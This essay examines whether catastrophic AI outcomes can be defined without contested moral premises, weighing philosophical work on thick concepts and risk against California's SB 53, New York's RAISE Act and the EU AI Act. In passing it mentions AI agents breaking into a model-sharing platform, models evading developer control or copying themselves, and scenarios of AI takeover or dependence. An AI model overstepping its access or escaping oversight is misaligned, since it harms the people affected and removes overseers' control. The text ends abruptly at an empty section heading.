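# Can catastrophic AI outcomes be defined without contested moral premises?

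## What it would mean to define a catastrophe without moral premises

An AI catastrophe is, roughly, an event in which AI systems, or people using them, do damage on a very large scale. Governments, AI companies, forecasters and philosophers have tried to define the term more exactly, but their definitions differ. Some are based on deaths and financial losses, others on human extinction or the loss of human control, and a few on lost value, which leaves the reader to decide what is valuable. People with opposed moral views could more easily make laws and plans together if they shared one definition. A purely factual definition seems the most obvious one to share, though it is hard to tell whether one exists and whether it would really be free of moral assumptions.

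OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and it counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident among severe harms. The *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rulebook for its most dangerous models, sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the rulebook is on the way.) An accident that killed 400 people would therefore meet the threshold in the first document but not the second, and this could happen even if everyone at OpenAI agreed about how bad 400 deaths are.

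### Words that describe, words that evaluate, and words that do both

A descriptive definition, such as "more than 50 people die", uses no evaluative words, so facts alone determine whether an event meets it. An evaluative definition, such as "the world loses most of what makes it worth living in", uses words like good, bad, value, desirable or harm, and nobody can apply it without making a value judgement. The line between the two kinds of word is less clear than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives square, wombat and unequal in income as plainly descriptive terms, but concedes that a neutral account of the difference can do little better than a long list of the words that people would generally consider factual.

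Many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. To call an act selfish is usually to criticise it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. In a 1985 book, the philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, in contrast to thin concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate but describe very little. Williams held that facts about the world guide the use of a thick concept, and that its use often gives somebody a reason to act.

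Catastrophe looks like a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Hardly anyone would call a huge, sudden earthquake in an empty desert a catastrophe, or a spiteful remark, though the remark is bad. "It was a catastrophe, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. But the badness may not be part of the word's meaning. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation in words like "lewd" and "cruel" is background that speakers normally take for granted and that an objector can set aside. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can coherently say that the carnival was fun but should have been lewder. If Väyrynen is right, a statute could use "catastrophic" as a bare label for a number of deaths, and a reader could accept the label without accepting any moral view.

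The harder dispute is over whether the descriptive part of a thick concept can be separated from the evaluative part. John McDowell argued in 1981 that it cannot. If the concept of catastrophe could be split into a verdict ("this is terrible") and a value-free description that covered exactly the same events, a person who had learned only the description could pick out every catastrophe, including new kinds, without any idea of why people mind them. McDowell thought this impossible. He held that an outsider who cannot enter, even in imagination, into the outlook behind a moral word will not be able to predict how insiders apply it to new cases, so on his view no such description exists.

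McDowell discusses virtues in a close-knit community, but his argument also applies to catastrophes. Such an outsider, given a list of floods, famines and shipwrecks, could not tell from the list whether to add the collapse of a banking system, the disappearance of a language, or a painless dictatorship that never ends. People who do extend the list rely on a sense of what matters.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in 2009 that the outsider's failure proves less than McDowell's followers suppose. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has some features, of the kind distributions have, that make any distribution with them good. The word does not specify which features those are. Evaluation and description are then separate, but the outsider still fails because only someone with views about good distributions can identify them. "Catastrophe"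 would work the same way. It would mean a very bad event with features of some general type, such as loss on a large scale, that make any event with them very bad. For words like "courageous", they add a second value judgement inside the description. A courageous act accepts danger for the sake of goods that outweigh it, so one must already know which aims are good to apply the word.

Both sides therefore accept that knowing the value-free content of a thick word is not enough to know where the word applies. One could reject both views by insisting that a patient observer might learn to track the insiders' usage through factual similarities alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the evidence so far against this, because philosophers have a poor record of finding such descriptions, even for a word as familiar as "cruel". A lawmaker who defines an AI catastrophe as "more than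 50 deaths" is probably substituting a number for the concept, rather than discovering what "catastrophe" meant all along. We should then ask whether the number is a good substitute, and for what purpose.

### The earlier argument about risk

Researchers who study the dangers of nuclear power, chemicals and mining had much the same argument decades ago. The standard technical view treated risk as a function of the probability of an event and the size of its bad consequences, both of which experts could in principle measure. The psychologist Slovic (1997) attacked this view in *The Risk Game* by looking at how analysts add up deaths. If they report the reduction in life expectancy, the death of a child counts for more than the death of a pensioner. If they report the number of deaths, the two count the same, and so do a sudden death and one that follows years of painful illness. Slovic's point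 is that giving deaths equal weight needs a moral defence, just as giving them unequal weights does.

Slovic also found that experts tend to equate riskiness with expected mortality, the average number of deaths to be expected. Members of the public also care whether a danger is dreaded, whether people chose it, whether its burdens fall fairly, and how it affects future generations. Slovic regards these concerns as legitimate values, not mistakes that better education would remove. A defender of the technical view can answer that these features affect how people react to a risk but are not part of what makes it a risk, just as an eye's colour is not part of what makes it an eye. Slovic instead compares risk to games, which have no single feature in common.

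Slovic concludes from this that there is no such thing as objective risk and that defining risk is an exercise of power. The second claim holds up better than the first. Once somebody has chosen a measure, opponents who count the deaths carefully will reach the same total. Values enter earlier, in the choice of what to count. Fischhoff and Kadvany (2011) say in the heading of their conclusion to *Defining risk* that how risk is measured depends on what we value.

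Philosophers have since joined the two debates. Niklas Möller argues that risk is a thick concept. Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical hypotheses that contain a variable whose definition presupposes a value judgement, such as a hypothesis about what raises well-being. Alexandrova thinks these claims can still be objective if researchers make the value judgement explicit and check whether the people concerned dispute it. "AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century" is a mixed claim unless its definition of catastrophe is purely descriptive.

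### Three questions to put to a definition

A definition of catastrophe can depend on morality in three ways, and each raises a separate question. The dependence can be in the definition's wording, in which outcomes it classifies as catastrophes, or in the choice of what to measure.

1. Wording: does the definition contain a value word?
2. Verdicts: could two people who agree on all the facts, but differ morally, classify the same event differently?
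3. Measure: would those two people agree that this is the right thing to measure?

Definitions that use evaluative words usually require moral judgment to apply, but the two don't always go together. "Severe harm" is evaluative language, yet OpenAI's rulebook stipulates what the phrase means, so applying it is mostly a matter of counting casualties and dollars. "An event that kills a million persons" contains no obvious value word, but applying it can involve a moral disagreement about what counts as a person. Two people might agree on every fact about a million conscious machines, including that they are conscious, and still disagree about whether permanently switching them off kills a million persons.

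The choice of measure is the hardest problem for descriptive definitions, as coal mining shows. Slovic reports that between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Suppose an official declares that mining has become safer if accidental deaths per million tons have fallen. The definition passes on wording and verdicts, because it contains no value word and an energy planner and a union leader can check the same records and agree that mining meets it. The union leader will still reject it, because a miner's chance of dying at work went up, and will propose deaths per thousand employees instead. That measure is equally factual and gives the opposite answer.

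A contested moral premise divides them, meaning a moral claim that a definition depends on and that informed, reasonable people reject. Here the premise is that the country's need for a given amount of coal sets the standard, rather than the danger to each miner. The premise isn't in the text of the definition, so editing the text for neutral language would not remove it.

The same goes for a threshold, the amount of a measured quantity at which an event starts to count. No fact about the world makes 50 deaths the right number. But people accept thresholds they could not defend in detail. A driver can keep to a speed limit without believing that going one mile per hour faster would be immoral. People can agree on a definition for a practical purpose more easily than they can agree on what matters, so whether they accept a definition depends largely on its purpose.

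### The work that definitions do

If a definition triggers legal duties, a company, a regulator and eventually a court must be able to reach the same answer from the available records, preferably soon after the event. The definition can be morally crude. It also needs a fairly low threshold, because a duty to report only after civilisation had collapsed would be of little use.

Forecasters need a definition that makes their probabilities comparable. If one gives a catastrophe a probability of 5 percent and another gives it 20 percent, the difference is evidence about their views of AI only if both have the same event in mind. Somebody must also be able to check whether the event has happened, which is hard if the definition requires permanence. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not be certain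 that it would last, however permanent it seemed.

A definition used to set priorities, by contrast, has to reflect what matters and by how much, because a mistake sends money and attention to the wrong danger. OpenAI says it set a high bar in its rulebook for this reason, so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Greaves also writes mainly for this purpose, and concentrates on evaluative definitions, treating more purely descriptive ones as a separate option.

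These demands conflict. A threshold of 50 deaths is workable in a statute, but as a guide to priorities it puts an industrial accident in the same class as human extinction. "About as bad as human extinction" is suitable for ranking dangers, but no court could apply it to an incident report. A forecaster might prefer the statute's wording for its clarity but still think it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's two thresholds are far apart, which makes sense because the company needs definitions for two of these purposes.

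### Six invented outcomes

Definitions that look alike often classify particular cases differently. The six outcomes below are invented. In each one, everyone knows the facts, so any remaining disagreement is about morals or about the definition.

- Single attack: terrorists use an AI system to plan an attack that kills 60 people at once.
- Scattered deaths: faulty medical advice from AI systems kills 20,000 people in a year, one by one.
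- Comfortable dependence: people live well, but AI systems make every major decision, and nobody can ever reverse the arrangement.
- Lasting dictatorship: a small group uses AI to rule everyone for good, and few people die in the process.
- Peaceful succession: humans freely choose to have no more children, and flourishing conscious AIs follow them.
- Suffering artificial minds: vast numbers of artificial minds suffer, while no human comes to any harm.

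A rule that requires more than 50 deaths from a single incident would count the attack that kills 60 people but may well exclude the medical failures that kill 20,000 in scattered cases. Slovic raised the same difficulty when asking whether 50 passenger deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 in one plane crash. People who only add up deaths will find the rule absurd. There is a reason to keep it for anyone who thinks a sudden mass killing damages a society in ways that the same number of separate deaths does not, but that extra damage would have to be very large to outweigh the difference between 20,000 deaths and 60.

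People disagree about whether comfortable dependence on AI would be a catastrophe because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks only the quality of experience counts would conclude that little has gone wrong, while someone who also values governing oneself would conclude that humanity has lost something enormous, even though casualty figures would not measure that loss.

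A lasting dictatorship poses a different problem for definitions that count deaths, because almost everyone would call it a catastrophe. A definition that leaves it out misses something that people with otherwise opposed views all care about, which is a worse fault than taking sides on a question that divides them.

Peaceful succession ends the human species, so any definition based on human extinction includes it unless the definition makes an exception. Greaves, taking an impartial point of view, holds that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Someone with a particular loyalty to humanity can accept every fact in the story and still consider it a disaster. Some people will object to the ending only if somebody forced it on the last generation, and in this story the choice is free.

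Every definition that counts only what happens to humans excludes the suffering artificial minds. The story stipulates that these minds are conscious and suffer. In practice, people would argue about that first, but their disagreement would be factual and would not show whether a machine's suffering ought to count.

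## California's and New York's threshold: fifty people or a billion dollars

The figure of more than 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework matches California law. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", to assess that risk and to report serious incidents to the state. New York copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word in March 2026, and it has since appeared in proposals before Congress. The definition looks like a good candidate for a purely descriptive one, because applying it mostly means counting casualties and dollars.

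### What the statute covers

The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is one long sentence with several conditions, all of which a risk must meet. The first is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute attaches no probability to either word. An insurer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion immaterial, while most people would call the same chance of killing a million people material. Deciding whether a risk is material requires weighing how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be. That is partly a value judgement, although lawyers use the word every day and can often predict how a court will read it.

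The developer's activity (developing, storing, using or deploying the model) must also "materially contribute" to the damage. The toll must be either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
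- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model, like those behind chatbots). The second is risk from the federal government's lawful activity. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

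Companies must also report some much smaller events. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person gets hurt, that is a "critical safety incident", and the developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The 50-person threshold therefore mainly determines which dangers a company must plan for and assess in advance.

### How it sorts the six outcomes

The list of conduct narrows the definition more than the number does. The single attack counts if the terrorists release a nerve agent with expert-level help from the model. If they kill the same number of people with guns or a truck bomb, it doesn't count, however much the model helped, because conventional weapons are not on the list and the model stayed under its users' control.

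The 20,000 scattered deaths fall outside the definition because they don't arise from a single incident and because faulty medical advice is none of the three kinds of conduct. The type of conduct would exclude them even if they had all happened in one incident. Comfortable dependence and peaceful succession also fall outside the definition, since they involve no killing or destruction of property. The statute doesn't define "people," but a court is unlikely to interpret the word to include software, so the suffering of artificial minds probably doesn't count either.

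The most awkward omission is the lasting dictatorship, whose rulers use AI that obeys them. A model under their close supervision is neither evading control nor acting without oversight, so the rulers could confiscate far more than $1 billion in property and still not meet the definition. If they had captured the federal government and rewritten the law, the exclusion for lawful federal activity might protect them as well.

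At most one of the six outcomes therefore counts, and only if it involves a weapon the definition covers. Human extinction would count if a model had helped somebody engineer the virus that caused it, but it would be in the same class as a chemical release that seriously injures 51 people.

### How the number moved

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's term "critical harm" covered mass casualties (with no number specified), damage of at least $500 million, and other grave harms of comparable severity. A court applying that last category would have had to decide whether an unlisted harm was as severe as the listed ones. SB 53 has no such category, so it avoids that comparison, but it also cannot cover a disaster its drafters did not foresee.

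In July 2025 the bill's threshold was still more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The final law lowered the number to 50. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's term and number.

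| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial damage | Limit on adding up events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | none |
| SB 53, July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | one incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | one incident |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | none |
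| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | one incident |

Halving the casualty threshold widens a definition, but other changes narrowed these two. The July version of SB 53 covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack. The final version covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack by a criminal gang that uses a model as a skilled assistant. The July version would also have covered a model that stole $100 from each of 20 million people over a year, because the $2 billion in thefts could form one "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final wording, the developer could argue that these were 20 million separate incidents of $100 each.

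New York's amendment changed the act's legal consequences as well as its wording. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the original act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law combines a lower threshold with weaker duties, which may make it easier to accept for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

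### What counts, and for how much

Anyone who uses this definition to measure how bad an event is makes several commitments that it doesn't state. One is that a serious injury counts for as much as a death. An incident that kills 51 people meets the threshold, and so does one that kills nobody and seriously injures 51. The US Department of Transportation, which compares the two when deciding whether a safer road is worth building, counts an injury in its "serious" category as about a tenth of a death. SB 53's definitions section doesn't define serious injury, so the phrase may well cover graver injuries than that category does, such as lifelong paralysis. Counting every serious injury the same as a death is still a choice, and there is a practical case for it. In the first days after a chemical attack, nobody knows how many of the injured will survive, and a company shouldn't have to wait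 to find out whether its duties apply.

The requirement of a single incident involves a more disputed judgement. People who add up deaths will reject it, but denying that deaths add up does not justify it either. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses, so numbers alone do not make an outcome worse. On that view, each of the 60 victims of the single attack loses no more by dying alongside the others. As a measure of badness, the rule therefore depends entirely on the wider damage that a sudden mass killing does, such as hospitals too full to treat other patients, a town that loses most of its doctors at once, or widespread fear. That damage varies greatly between incidents, and the statute does not require any of it.

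A better defence is that other laws already deal with scattered deaths. A patient's family can sue over bad medical advice, and regulators can withdraw a product that keeps hurting people. Courts and regulators are much less prepared for a sudden release of a new pathogen. On this reading, SB 53 covers the part of the problem that existing institutions handle worst. That is a sensible aim for a statute, but it doesn't justify reserving the word "catastrophe" for the events the statute covers.

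The financial trigger gives more weight to people who own more property, whereas the casualty trigger counts rich and poor victims equally. A cyberattack that destroyed 1,000 homes worth $1 million each would cause $1 billion in damage, and so would one that destroyed 20,000 homes worth $50,000 each, although the second would leave twenty times as many households without a home. The statute includes intangible property, but both states have a separate provision that excludes lost equity value from property damage. Without that provision, a routine 0.1 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion could meet the threshold, because it would reduce the company's market value by $1.5 billion.

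The exclusion for lawful federal activity is political. Suppose a military AI system kills 60 civilians in a lawful strike. A pacifist and a general might agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether the law should call the risk of such strikes catastrophic. A less partisan explanation for the exclusion is that a US state has little power to regulate the federal government. That justifies leaving the strike out of a California statute, but a definition meant for everyone would need another reason to exclude it.

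### Twenty million dollars a person

The two triggers seem to put a price on a life. If losing $1 billion is as serious as 50 deaths, each death is equivalent to a $20 million loss. Government economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that value for 2024. At that value, $1 billion corresponds to 73 deaths, so the value implied by SB 53 seems to be about one and a half times the department's. If "thousands" of people in OpenAI's rulebook means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the same calculation gives $100 million per person.

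These prices are weak evidence of how legislators value lives. A rule with two alternative triggers implies only that either loss is enough to set off the same duties, not that anybody would be indifferent between them. Similarly, a smoke alarm that responds to either smoke or heat doesn't set an exchange rate between the two. California's legislators also doubled the implied price of a life, from $10 million to $20 million, when they lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the dollar figure alone, which would be a strange way to revise a considered view of what lives are worth.

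Such rules are ordinary. For example, EM-DAT, the international disaster database maintained at the University of Louvain in Belgium, includes a disaster if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a declaration of emergency or a call for international help. People don't take this to mean that one death is as bad as ten people being made temporarily homeless. The death threshold is a fifth of California's because the database exists to keep records, and researchers can exclude entries they consider too minor from their analysis. The emergency criterion relies on a judgement a government has already made, so the database's staff don't have to decide how bad a disaster was.

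Because the two triggers are separate, however, an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property meets neither, though almost anyone would think it worse than one that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing. A legislator with an exchange rate between lives and money in mind would add the two losses together. SB 53 avoids putting a price on life by accepting this anomaly, but it still treats a purely financial loss as grounds for the same duties as a mass killing. Anyone who thinks money should never count alongside lives will object to that.

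Inflation will also change the balance between the triggers, because the definition doesn't adjust for it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years, while the 50-person trigger would stay the same. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk."

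### Contributing to a death

People who agree on the facts of an attack can still disagree about whether a model "materially contributed" to enough deaths to meet the threshold, because they use different baselines. Suppose that a terrorist group could have killed 40 people with a chemical weapon on its own, and that a model's advice raised the toll to 60. On the counterfactual account of harm, which is common in philosophy, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that standard, the model's help accounts for 20 deaths, well below the threshold. But one could equally say that the model contributed to an attack that killed 60 people, which is above the threshold.

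Competition between AI companies makes the choice of baseline more important. Suppose the group could have had the same advice from a rival company's model. On the simple counterfactual account, the first company's model then harmed nobody, because it left nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. The rival could make the same argument, so neither company would have harmed anyone. Philosophers regard cases like this as a serious problem for the account, since an assassin harms his victim even if a second assassin would otherwise have killed him. One response is to compare the victims' situation with their situation before the attack. Another is to ask whether the act helped cause the deaths, regardless of what would have happened without it.

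SB 53 partly settles the matter through its exclusion for public information. The law excuses a developer if the same information was available from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a library book but not a competitor's chatbot. In effect, the drafters chose to compare the actual world with one in which no foundation models offered the information. That choice is reasonable for a law about the risks of a whole technology, but a company that sees itself as responsible only for the difference its own product makes could reject it.

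New York's original act dealt with human intermediaries in more detail. Harm done by a person using the model was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or mitigated the harm by reasonable means. The amended act has no such test, though a large developer may still argue that somebody else was responsible. Judging whether a precaution was reasonable would have required more than facts, because it depends on how much cost and inconvenience a company should bear to protect strangers.

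A different question about the baseline is whether lives saved should offset deaths. Imagine that a model's advice helps hospitals save 50,000 people in a year and also helps somebody release a pathogen that kills 100. Under SB 53, all 100 deaths count, and the lives saved don't offset them. Someone who cares only about total welfare may think this misses the point, since the net effect is 49,900 lives saved. Most people probably think that a company's good works elsewhere don't make a massacre permissible, and SB 53 is consistent with that view.

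A court can end disputes about a baseline by picking one. Companies could then follow the ruling without agreeing with the judge's reasons, much as they follow tax rules.

### Agreement for different reasons

The best defence of the threshold as a whole is that people can support it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that legal systems often depend on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. People can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species because they believe God created it, because it might yield a medicine, or because they find it beautiful. Similarly, a utilitarian, a Catholic and a libertarian will explain differently why a nerve-gas attack that kills 60 people is wrong, but they can agree that AI companies should plan to prevent it without giving up their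 own explanations.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a more ambitious kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to get better terms. Rawls was writing about a society's basic principles, and no one's moral outlook specifies a threshold of 50. The three people above might all sincerely endorse the principle that companies should guard against mass killing, but their agreement on exactly 50 is closer to Sunstein's kind, or may be only a truce.

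Under the casualty trigger, people can agree to treat an event as serious if it kills more than 50 people in one of the listed ways, without first settling their philosophical differences. The financial trigger has weaker support, although even someone who cares only about people can accept $1 billion in damage as a rough sign that many of them have lost homes or jobs. But people can support SB 53 without agreeing that only these events are bad enough to count. The utilitarian may still care most about the suffering artificial minds, and the libertarian about the dictatorship.

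### The same number in a federal bill

A bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress reuses the definition for another purpose, to limit when the government can block a model. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, was large enough (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion), and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users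 and the public.

California's definition determines which risks companies must prepare for. Under the federal draft, the government could act only against risks that meet the definition. A danger missing from California's definition may be left out of a company's published plan, but if the federal definition omitted it, the Commerce Department would have no case to bring. The federal draft would also omit more dangers because it changes "material" risk to "imminent" risk, and a gradual, comfortable dependence on AI might never be imminent on any particular day.

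The draft's list of causes is also shorter than the one in the policy proposals behind it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the bill represents its Advanced AI Framework. Quartz (2026) reported that a framework Anthropic published in June named four categories of catastrophic risk, the fourth being the use of AI to speed up AI development. Hashim says the draft has provisions on automated AI research elsewhere, but according to Politico, that danger is not among the grounds for blocking a model. It would be hard to add under this definition because faster research does not in itself cause casualties.

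Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the threshold in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic took the number directly from California law, and that its draft would neither absolve companies of liability nor replace the government's national security powers. He also conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. A discussion draft in the House of Representatives had borrowed the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

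Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replies that the thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Mowshowitz argues that the balance of power has since changed, partly because of incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a compromise is close to what Rawls describes as a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of forces behind it. Legislators may well settle on a lower number, but even a threshold of one death would leave out a dictatorship that came to power without killing anyone.

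## The European Union's definition: health, rights and society as a whole

The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) by what a general-purpose AI model could damage: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or "the society as a whole". It gives no figure for deaths or losses. Harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole could include a bloodless dictatorship, but these categories also bring values into the definition, so anyone who calls it neutral has to explain whose values they are.

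To count, a risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on the five things above. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the companies that build products on it and the people who use them. The Union passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, which helps explain why the definition mentions the market alongside human rights.

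The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but none of its 68 definitions is of harm. Recital 110 of the Act, one of the explanatory notes that guide courts without binding them, gives examples instead, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes, discriminatory content, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city or community. The recital doesn't mention human extinction, though the definition doesn't exclude it.

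The Act sets a much lower bar for a "serious incident", which companies must report. One death is enough, and so is a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights. If an AI hiring tool unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her religion, that could be a serious incident.

Neither definition has changed since 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the first formal amendments to the Act. They took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments revised only one existing definition, "safety component", and added two for smaller companies. A marked-up text by another law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording on systemic risks and serious incidents is unchanged. The Commission's AI Office gained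 the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Four listed risks, and others that companies must find

The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives them little idea how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company that follows it is complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

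- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging;
- loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation: a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

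The description of loss of control is almost purely factual, since engineers could in principle test whether they can still shut a model down. Harmful manipulation needs a standard for when persuasion becomes distortion, and AI companies have handled it differently in their own policies. If a party uses AI to write a different message for each of 10 million voters, its supporters may call that canvassing while its opponents call it manipulation, even if they agree on what every message contained.

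Signatories must also look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. They start from the five things named in the Act and consider examples such as threats to privacy, democratic processes, the environment and "non-human welfare", as well as concentration of power. They then check each candidate against the Act's conditions. Some features, such as speed or being hard to reverse, make a risk more likely to qualify, but none is essential, so a disaster doesn't have to be permanent to count.

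For the four listed risks, the Code requires a company to define measurable tiers of danger based on what its models can do. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objected to an earlier draft that put risks to fundamental rights on a secondary list, and expected companies to favour dangers they can quantify. In the final text, rights are one of the five starting points, but the list of four mentions them only as something that manipulation could undermine. Companies therefore have the most discretion over the harms that most distinguish Europe's definition from California's.

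### Who decides what is acceptable

Once a signatory has identified a model's systemic risks, it may go ahead with the model only if those risks are "acceptable" under criteria it writes itself. It must justify the criteria, add a safety margin for errors in its testing, and include at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code doesn't set a maximum number of expected deaths or probability of disaster.

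Suppose two companies each estimate that releasing a new model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. The first company releases its model because it expects the model's medical uses to save many more lives. The second holds its model back because it thinks nobody may impose such a danger on strangers who never agreed to it. They agree on the facts and the arithmetic, and each could write a serious justification. The AI Office could reject either justification only by taking a side in a moral dispute.

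The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), a research group at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of tolerable risk but must do so in advance. It sees this as an advantage because companies can't quietly relax the level when a release is due. They can still revise their criteria later if they record how and why. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies also take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

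### The six outcomes under European law

The EU's definition improves most clearly on a body count in the case of a lasting dictatorship, which would destroy rights that the Act protects. The Code also names concentration of power and threats to democratic processes as risks to consider. However, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so rulers who relied on purpose-built military systems might fall outside it.

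Comfortable dependence is harder to classify. It closely matches the Code's description of loss of control if nobody can shut the AI systems down, however well people live. The match is weaker if people could shut them down but no longer know how to run a power grid without them. The Code directs companies to settle doubtful cases by how probable and severe the harm is, but people who live well under AI rule have been harmed only on some views of what makes a life go well.

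The single attack can count even if the weapon is a truck bomb, because public security covers more than the weapons on California's list. But if an older, weaker model could have given the same help, the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The 20,000 scattered deaths clearly concern public health, and Europe has no single-incident rule to exclude them, but they may not meet the same condition, because weaker models also give bad medical advice, and probably more of it. Each death could still be a serious incident, so the law might require a report on each one even if it doesn't class the risk as systemic.

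The phrase "non-human welfare" leaves a little room for artificial minds. Its drafters may well have been thinking of animals, but the wording doesn't exclude software that suffers. A company would still have to place that suffering under one of the five headings, most likely "society as a whole", and so decide whether such minds belong to society. Peaceful succession raises a similar question, because it ends human society without violating anybody's rights. A court could reasonably rule either way on whether the definition covers it.

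### The price of open wording

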